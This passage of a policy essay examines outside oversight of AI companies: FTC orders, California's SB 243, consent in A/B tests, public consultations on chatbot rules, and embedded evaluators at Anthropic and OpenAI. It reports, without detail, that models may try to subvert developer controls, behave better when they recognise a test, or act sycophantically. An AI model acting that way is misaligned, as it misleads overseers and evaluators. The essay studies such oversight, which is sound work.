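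Common Sense Media's method also has weaknesses. It used scripted prompts rather than real teenagers, and a dozen accounts cannot establish how often alerts fail across a huge user base. OpenAI may also have changed other things about ChatGPT between the two rounds. The organization takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), though that makes its harsh verdict more credible. Its test came closer to a policy experiment than OpenAI's data on break reminders did, because it compared ChatGPT before and after the launch. OpenAI's figure covered every teenager who saw a reminder but lacked a comparison.

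Common Sense Media could not compel a correction, however, and OpenAI simply rejected its findings.

### What courts, the FTC and California can demand

People who sue a company can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so they might learn what the company left out of its public account, such as what testers had warned about or why managers rejected a safeguard. A court can award damages or order the company to change its product. Panzer (2026) noted in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that seven suits in 2025 accused ChatGPT of causing psychological harm. By June 2026, people had filed at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies, and Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026).

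Lawsuits can force companies to make large changes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, to settle claims that it had designed the apps to be addictive. But it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death when the person had other troubles. If the parties settle early, the public may never see the evidence. A judge also hears about the people who sue, but not about users a safeguard may have helped.

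In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) ordered seven companies that offer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders are compulsory. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel an order, but the FTC can go to court if the company fails to comply, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

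FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) demands information close to what outsiders lack. It gives each company 45 days to file a report that one of its officials has sworn to. The company must describe the safeguards it considered or tested and explain why it did not adopt some of them. This covers the results that Frazier fears companies will hide. The order also asks how the company makes money from users' engagement and who approves each release. For each age group, it asks for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of daily minutes, which would reveal the heavy users whom OpenAI's average conceals.

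The public will see much less of this than the FTC does. The agency reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. It does not use the answers to punish the companies that supplied them, though they can inform later cases. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex that such studies usually take about five years but that he expects to publish this one in 2027. He picked only a few firms so that the report would not be badly out of date when it appeared. It may be anyway, since OpenAI introduced age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens after the orders went out.

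Ferguson says he does not want "to learn about the market through enforcement." Ball makes the same argument for patience, but Ferguson can compel companies to supply the information he is waiting for. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the FTC has since opened a separate investigation and is preparing to request documents and testimony from executives.

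California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, sets fixed duties for AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law may cover some chatbots not designed purely for companionship, so it could well apply to ChatGPT.

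An operator may offer such a chatbot only if the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured because an operator breaks these rules can sue for an order to stop, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

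A company cannot drop these duties because they reduce usage, as it could its own safeguards. But the three-hour rule suggests that legislators also rely on guesswork. By OpenAI's figures, under 2 percent of teenagers ever chat for three hours without stopping, so the required reminder would reach very few. Most of the duties toward minors apply only if the operator *knows* a user's age, so a company may be better off legally if it does not try hard to find out. The law does not specify whether predicting a user's age counts as knowing it.

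From July 2027 operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They have to describe their protocols and count the crisis referrals they issued. The count alone will show little, because it leaves out people who needed a referral and didn't get one, which is the failure Common Sense Media says it found. A chatbot that issued 750 referrals and missed 250 people would have the same count as one that issued 750 and missed nobody.

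An earlier version of the bill was stronger. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to submit to regular independent audits. The final law drops both requirements. It tells operators to measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods," but limits the annual report to a list of items that doesn't include the measurement. California had the authority to make companies publish the number of cases they detect, which is needed to calculate what share led to referrals, but chose not to use it.

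### Experiments on people who have not agreed

Users in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had not volunteered to take part in a study of flattery. Companies run such tests constantly, and most are harmless, such as trials of a new button. But one test of users' emotions caused an uproar that still influences the debate.

*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Facebook left out some friends' posts containing positive words for one group, some containing negative words for another, and a random selection for comparison groups. Software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative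 posts did the reverse. The effects were at most about one word in a thousand.

Critics objected more to Facebook's attempt to worsen people's moods without telling them than to the size of the effect. Some of those people may have been depressed or under eighteen. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but few users read the policy, and Facebook added "research" to its list of uses only months after the experiment. Federal rules on consent mainly cover government-funded research, so they did not bind Facebook. An ethics board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, did not review the experiment because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published an expression of concern that participants may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

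Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, defended such experiments in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). Facebook's software already selected which posts people saw, and nobody knew how the selection affected them. Some people thought gloomy posts made readers gloomy, while others thought friends' cheerful posts made readers feel inadequate. However Facebook arranged the feed, it was imposing an untested practice on everyone. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to regard a trial of two practices as more suspect than giving one of them to all users.

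The illusion seems to be common. Meyer, Heck, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 5,000 people for *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*. Many disapproved of randomly comparing two policies, such as two ways of reminding doctors of safety steps, even though they would have accepted either policy for everyone.

The GPT-4o episode supports her argument. The A/B test exposed a small number of people to a sycophantic model, while the release exposed hundreds of millions. OpenAI erred by testing for the wrong thing and then releasing the model, but a ban on testing would have left it with even less information. Public anger at experiments may also lead companies to withhold their results, since people attacked Facebook over a study it could have left unpublished.

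A small test can miss a serious harm. Suppose an update causes 10 more people in every million to show signs of suicidal planning each week, on top of the 1,500 per million that OpenAI's estimate implies. If OpenAI released it to 500 million users, 5,000 more people would show these signs each week. A test with a million users in each group would yield about 1,510 cases with the update and 1,500 without it, but chance alone produces differences of about √(1,510 + 1,500), or 55. OpenAI would need about 120 million users in each group for the gap to reach even twice its standard error. This is a good reason to test models on difficult conversations before any user sees them, as OpenAI does.

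Meyer's argument is also strongest when nobody knows which version is better and either would be acceptable for everyone. Once OpenAI had good evidence that its October model responded better to suicidal users, it would have been wrong to keep half of them on the old one to get cleaner data. But OpenAI could have released the update to randomly chosen groups over several days and compared them during the rollout. Nobody would have waited long, and outsiders would have had better evidence than a before-and-after figure.

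Asking users to consent to tests would respect them more, but it would change who takes part. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI planned to let interested users opt in to some early tests. People who volunteer to try new chatbots may be unusually enthusiastic about them, and those most at risk may never sign up. For teenagers, OpenAI could ask parents for consent when they link their accounts, and many would probably agree to a trial as mild as one of break reminders. But the trial would leave out teenagers whose parents have not linked an account, for whom OpenAI has no parent to alert.

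## Public consultations on how AI models should behave

Since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it may remember old conversations or act as a romantic partner. Volunteering for a test, by contrast, gives users no say in what the company tests. OpenAI, for example, consulted clinicians about its safeguards for people in distress and then tried them on users it had not consulted. Public consultations could answer the complaint that outsiders have no part in making a company's rules. How well they do so depends on who chose the questions, who took part and whether the company had to act on the answers.

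### Collective Constitutional AI

Developers commonly shape a chatbot's behavior by asking paid raters to compare its answers and training it to produce the kind they prefer. Anthropic also uses Constitutional AI, a method that starts from a written list of principles, such as "Choose the response that is least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful." For each test prompt, a grader model picks whichever of two answers fits a principle better, and Anthropic trains the chatbot on these choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than raters' opaque choices.

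Anthropic employees had written Claude's list of principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, set out to learn what principles the public would write.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues used a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not track race, so the researchers could not balance the sample for it. They also admitted only people who reported discussing generative AI with friends or family in the past month and reading news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic or unintelligible statements. The researchers expected the filter to cause little bias because 58 percent of Americans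 had heard of ChatGPT. But discussing AI with friends or family is a much stricter requirement than having heard of ChatGPT, and people who take no interest in AI may still be affected by it.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own list. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that training could not achieve, which left 275. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) acknowledges that some of these removals were debatable. One rejected statement would have restricted access to AI for people with a criminal record. Participants raised most of the questions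 themselves, but these concerned only how the chatbot should answer, not whom Anthropic should sell it to or whether to build it.

### From votes to principles

Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus," which multiplies the probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with it:

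GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). A statement supported by 95 percent of the larger group but only half of the smaller one would have scored 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and failed, even though about 79 percent of all participants would have agreed with it.

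*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller of the two groups but does much less for minorities within a group. If everyone except a tenth of the larger group supports a statement, it scores 0.9 and passes easily, however badly it would affect that tenth.

Selecting for consensus also removed the hardest questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two groups disagreed about both, so neither was included. The principles that were included can also conflict with one another, as when fairness conflicts with candor. Huang and colleagues left it to the model to resolve such conflicts, so the public had no part in deciding how to handle them.

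The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." After merging, an idea that several people had submitted counted only once. But keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and Anthropic was not sure it had made the right choice.

According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the public's list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the staff-written constitution. The two lists shared about half of their concepts. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behavior more often than it prohibited bad behavior. Axios took the limited overlap as a sign of how removed Silicon Valley is from everyone else. That may be right, but the researchers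 ran the process only once, and a second sample of the public might also have written a list that only half matched the first.

### How the two models compared

Anthropic trained two small models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own. The training was otherwise identical, so any difference between the models beyond test noise had to come from the principles.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
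|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as judged by raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ test) | Less bias in all nine categories | More bias in all nine categories |

A gap of 22 points in the Elo scores calculated from raters' judgements means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues describe this gap as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference. The public's rules lowered performance little, if at all, and reduced bias most clearly on disability, which the public list had emphasized.

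The public model also answered some questions that the standard model avoided. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and the public model declined more often to give an opinion on politics. As a result, its answers to survey questions were slightly less similar to those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the standard model's were.

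Anthropic also released the anonymized votes and code from this policy experiment, so critics can rerun the selection with a different cutoff. They cannot check OpenAI's figures on users in distress in this way. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. The raters were paid workers from another platform, so the study does not show whether the people who chose the rules liked the resulting chatbot.

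Anthropic invited members of the public to take part with the words "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" It used their rules to shape a research model and found that they worked about as well as its own. But Anthropic had not promised to adopt the public's list, and when it published the results, Claude still ran on the constitution its employees had curated. With its Claude 3 models in 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. Claude's constitution is still Anthropic's own document, although the company credits contributors "at Anthropic and beyond."

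### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began by paying others to design ways of consulting the public. In 2023 it gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, which a committee of its employees and outside experts had chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, which made them more approving of how models behave. One team worked with American participants to write guidelines on divisive topics, including vaccines, and each guideline won more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

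These results suggest that a single survey of online volunteers is a weak basis for permanent rules, but also that people can agree on more than one might expect. OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to bring public input into its models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reports a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. The format made the choices more concrete than voting on a statement such as "AI should be respectful," but OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, so participants could not raise a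 subject it had left out.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched participants' rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and the company acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training, so the 80 percent figure may overstate how closely the Spec's text matches participants' views.

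Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Proposals to change rules higher in OpenAI's hierarchy of instructions were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants. It listed "legitimacy concerns" among the limitations because people may find a largely automated process hard to follow.

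OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. Participants judged each answer in isolation, and might have ranked a piece of erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional dependence. They also could not see what would happen if millions of people used a permissive rule for political manipulation. If their rankings had been binding, the company might have had to adopt rules that the same people would have rejected after more thought. This supports a better consultation as much as a company veto, and Meta had already tried a more thorough format.

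### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta sponsored a weekend of discussions in October 2023 with 1,545 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy, designed and ran the forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals, discussed the proposals in small groups by video and questioned experts. They completed the same survey before and after. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without taking part.

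Meta chose the topic and the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) goes too far in claiming that the results apply to each country's general population because the researchers weighted the sample to match it. Only about a third of the people pollsters interviewed were interested in attending, and only 39 percent of those invited finished, compared with 74 percent of the control group. Weighting by age and education cannot correct for an unusual interest in AI. About 60 percent of the Americans who took part had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, probably a far higher share than in the country as a whole.

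The weekend of discussions taught some participants what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate," or invent false information. The share of American participants who knew this rose from 34 to 50 percent, though half still could not answer the question afterward.

On romance, the results were clear. These are the shares in favor after the discussions:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
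|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance | 78% | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| Let informed users do as they like with chatbots, including romance | 38% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 63% | 58% | 62% | 52% |

Support for the limit on romance was already between 68 and 78 percent before the discussions, and hearing the counterarguments did not weaken it. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), which announced the results, highlighted that majorities thought AI had a positive impact, accepted humanlike chatbots and wanted them to use past conversations, as long as people were informed. Its list of key findings left out the limit on romance.

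In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document on what its chatbots could say. The document permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The forum's proposal had concerned chatbots in general, but participants who opposed chatbot romance for anyone presumably opposed it for children too. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), US Senator Hawley wrote that Meta had confirmed the reports and retracted the rules only after they became public. He demanded that the company preserve its records and hand over documents.

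Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum's results guided its decisions about chatbot memory and user notifications, and helped persuade a team to give AI agents a more neutral default style. It adds that participants' concern for vulnerable users "has informed our product strategy." An earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality, with more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries, contributed to a tool that detects speech and helps creators mute it.

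These changes may well be improvements. But Meta had commercial reasons to want chatbots that remember their users, and it was free to act on only the answers that suited it. The employees who wrote the rules on romance may have rejected the forum's view, or may never have heard of it. Outsiders cannot tell, because Meta had no duty to explain why it departed from the result. The published forum report at least let the public see the contradiction once the internal rules leaked.

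Meta continued its forums in October 2024, consulting 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, who supported personalized AI agents if users had control over them. In November 2025, companies including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in consulting 503 people in India and the United States for its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Participants were happy to let agents do repetitive, low-risk tasks, but were wary of medical and financial ones. Many became more open to autonomous agents if the user had to give final approval. In a separate forum on wearable devices that month, Meta asked who should decide the rules for the technology. That question comes closest to addressing the problem with these consultations, but Meta could ignore the answers to it too.

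### What the Oversight Board adds

Meta has shown that a company can bind itself to the decisions of outsiders. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. If the Board rules that a post should be restored, Meta must restore it unless doing so would break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, but Meta may reject those.

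Binding rulings on single posts are relatively easy for the company to accept, since one restored post rarely affects its business, but a binding vote on whether chatbots may flirt would apply to every conversation. Still, there is a good reason to expect more outside control over a chatbot than over posts. Stanford Law School's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) summarizes the law professor Evelyn Douek's distinction between letting a user post troubling content and producing it oneself, and Meta's chatbot rules govern what its own product produces.

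In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) uses the Board as his main example of a company imitating public institutions. He grants that its reasoned opinions can make moderation less arbitrary. But he argues that even binding rulings and a fair process for applying Meta's rules do not explain why Meta should have such power over public speech. In his words, "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship." On this view, company consultations can improve the process and the results, but they cannot supply public authorization for the company's power.

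Abiri's alternative is "public constitutional AI." A legislature, an agency or another body that people already recognize as entitled to make rules would adopt a model's principles, publish its reasons and revise the principles through public procedures. Representative groups of citizens could deliberate much as they did at Meta's forum, but the adopting body would have to follow their advice or justify departing from it. He would reserve this for systems that substantially affect matters such as speech, opportunities or legal decisions.

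Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among the governed that power is exercised rightfully. This creates a difficulty for his argument, because good company procedures might be enough to produce that belief. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that people regarded a process as trustworthy and legitimate when it combined AI with human steps such as a final vote. Abiri cites a survey in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in which legal form alone made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate, but signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. People can evidently come to accept rules that they had no real power to refuse. The stronger objection to company rules is therefore that the public never authorized them, whether or not it now accepts them.

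### Who else could write the rules

One argument for company-run consultations is that somebody has to decide how a model behaves before anyone can use it. Even refusing to discuss the moon landing reflects a choice about how to handle conspiracy theories. If Congress has not made that choice, the developer must, and asking 1,000 people is better than asking nobody. This justifies letting companies write the first rules, but it doesn't show that they should also decide which of the public's answers to accept without having to explain why.

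Legislatures are also badly placed to write such rules in detail. The Model Spec, for instance, tells models to generally fulfill requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum," and OpenAI notes that people could interpret this sentence in many ways. A parliament that enacted it would leave most of the decisions to whoever trained the model. Training on written principles is also difficult. Collective Constitutional AI expresses doubt that its training could have been done without close help from the method's inventors. Abiri's proposal partly meets the objection about detail, because agencies or supervised industry codes could supply it, as they do for other technical products.

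Company consultations can also include people in other countries, whom national legislatures do not represent. Frazier's Texan cannot vote in New York, and a Brazilian who uses an American chatbot cannot vote anywhere in the United States. Meta at least asked Brazilians what they thought. Abiri proposes letting countries add local rules to a general set, which would give the Brazilian a vote but also make models more expensive to build and maintain.

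The most serious reply is that a government with the power to write a chatbot's principles could use that power to protect itself. A ruling party could call for "balance" on its own scandals, or have models treat criticism of its policies as misinformation. Participants in OpenAI's survey disagreed with the Model Spec most on subjects such as politics and conspiracy theories, where a government would be most tempted to interfere. The Chinese survey adds to this worry because it suggests that giving censorship a proper legal form can make it more acceptable to the people it silences. Having enough competing companies with different rules offers some protection.

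The danger is much smaller if a law regulates only the procedure. Legislators could require a company that consults the public to publish the results and explain in writing why it rejected any of them, without dictating what a model says. OpenAI did much of this in 2025, when it listed the proposals it had and had not adopted. Under such a rule, Meta would have had to explain in 2024 why it was not following the view of more than 70 percent of participants in all four countries. That was over a year before reporters obtained its chatbot rules.

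## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The public learned what Meta allowed its chatbots to say to children only because the rules leaked. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few outside evaluators see internal material by agreement. These embedded evaluators work on a company's premises, use its equipment, and have access to models, records and staff that outside testers rarely had before.

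Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why these tests miss so much. A model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems work against their developers, cites the breach of Hugging Face, which arose long before anyone would have tested a final version. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

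An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have noticed the unauthorized traffic earlier, but that is not certain. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. The engineers already had all the access an evaluator could ask for.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

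On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed its Risk Reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows that information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

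EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment and workspace. Anthropic says they can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive details.

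Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Both get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic writes that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and conceded when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. This is the usual conflict of interest when a developer picks and pays its own certifier. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the people who run the Anthropic contract will presumably want to keep it.

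### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

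Two of the evaluators state the clearest terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, with six staff | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | The company's risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect bad behavior |
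| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions and must confirm what its employees say | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

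METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, looking for misbehavior that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He thinks OpenAI chose good partners without being forced to choose any, but has not yet kept Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as a way to meet the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge.

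Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

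OpenAI may ask evaluators to delay publication, for instance while it repairs a flaw that attackers could use, but it may not ask Apollo to cut a finding simply because it is unfavorable. The rule on employees' statements could matter more. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from test records. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but people often mention a problem in conversation before anyone writes it down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

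Transluce accepted the most awkward restriction, because it will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may publish results only on released models. One of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that serious risks can arise inside the company before release, but the public will learn nothing about those risks from this pilot.

The terms for outside evaluators have improved a good deal in a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) printed extracts from its contracts with outside testers. OpenAI reviewed and approved anything the testers published from the work and treated the contract terms as confidential. Transluce and Apollo can now disclose the conditions they worked under and how those conditions limited their conclusions.

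### What the public gets to read

Three weeks after the October announcement, METR published a detailed assessment of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

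This is better than a silent omission, but readers still have to take METR's judgement on trust. Much of the missing evidence was ambiguous, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite unsure how to interpret it. A financial auditor also withholds a client's ledgers, but has compared them with published accounting rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Ball's argument from ignorance applies to evaluators as well as legislators, and redactions make that ignorance harder to reduce.

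One comparison that survived redaction, between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report, shows what an outsider can contribute. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A doubling mattered because the company's threshold for automated research depended on it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one, and only somebody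 who had read both could point that out.

### What bank examiners can compel

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf (2026) responds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks accept those supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he argues, "this sort of monitoring doesn't work."

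American examiners can inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, bank supervisors who find a problem start with a question, then give a warning and then an order. If necessary, they can freeze a product, block a dividend, require more capital or withdraw the bank's license. Supervisors use the mild measures far more often than the severe ones, but bankers take a warning seriously because they know an order can follow. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, since the money comes from the state or from a levy on the industry.

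An embedded evaluator has none of these powers. If OpenAI refuses to hand over a document, Transluce can complain to the committee and report the refusal, but it cannot go to court to get it. METR cannot put an Anthropic manager under oath, fine the company or order it to repair a safeguard. The companies chose these evaluators, and no law requires them to keep any. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks, and Transluce has not yet settled the details of the fuller assessment it hopes to carry out in early 2027. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion."

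Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent when AI companies pay so much. He keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic at around $400,000 a year. He expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for $80,000 would soon apply for a job there. If the company's funders match that salary for evaluators, he fears a repeat of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while Enron paid it millions.

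A nonprofit with enough money from other sources could escape part of this dilemma. Paying six people $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year. But it could hardly match the eight- or nine-figure packages that Karpf says companies offer their top engineers, so it might still lose its best people. OpenAI's rules for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can at least slow the movement of staff between an evaluator and the company.

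Regulators don't always use their legal powers. The Swiss regulator FINMA worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Bank examiners also do most of their work in secret. The law generally forbids an American bank to publish its supervisory rating, so depositors usually don't learn what the examiners thought. METR, by contrast, can tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic, as it did in November.

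### Why start without a law

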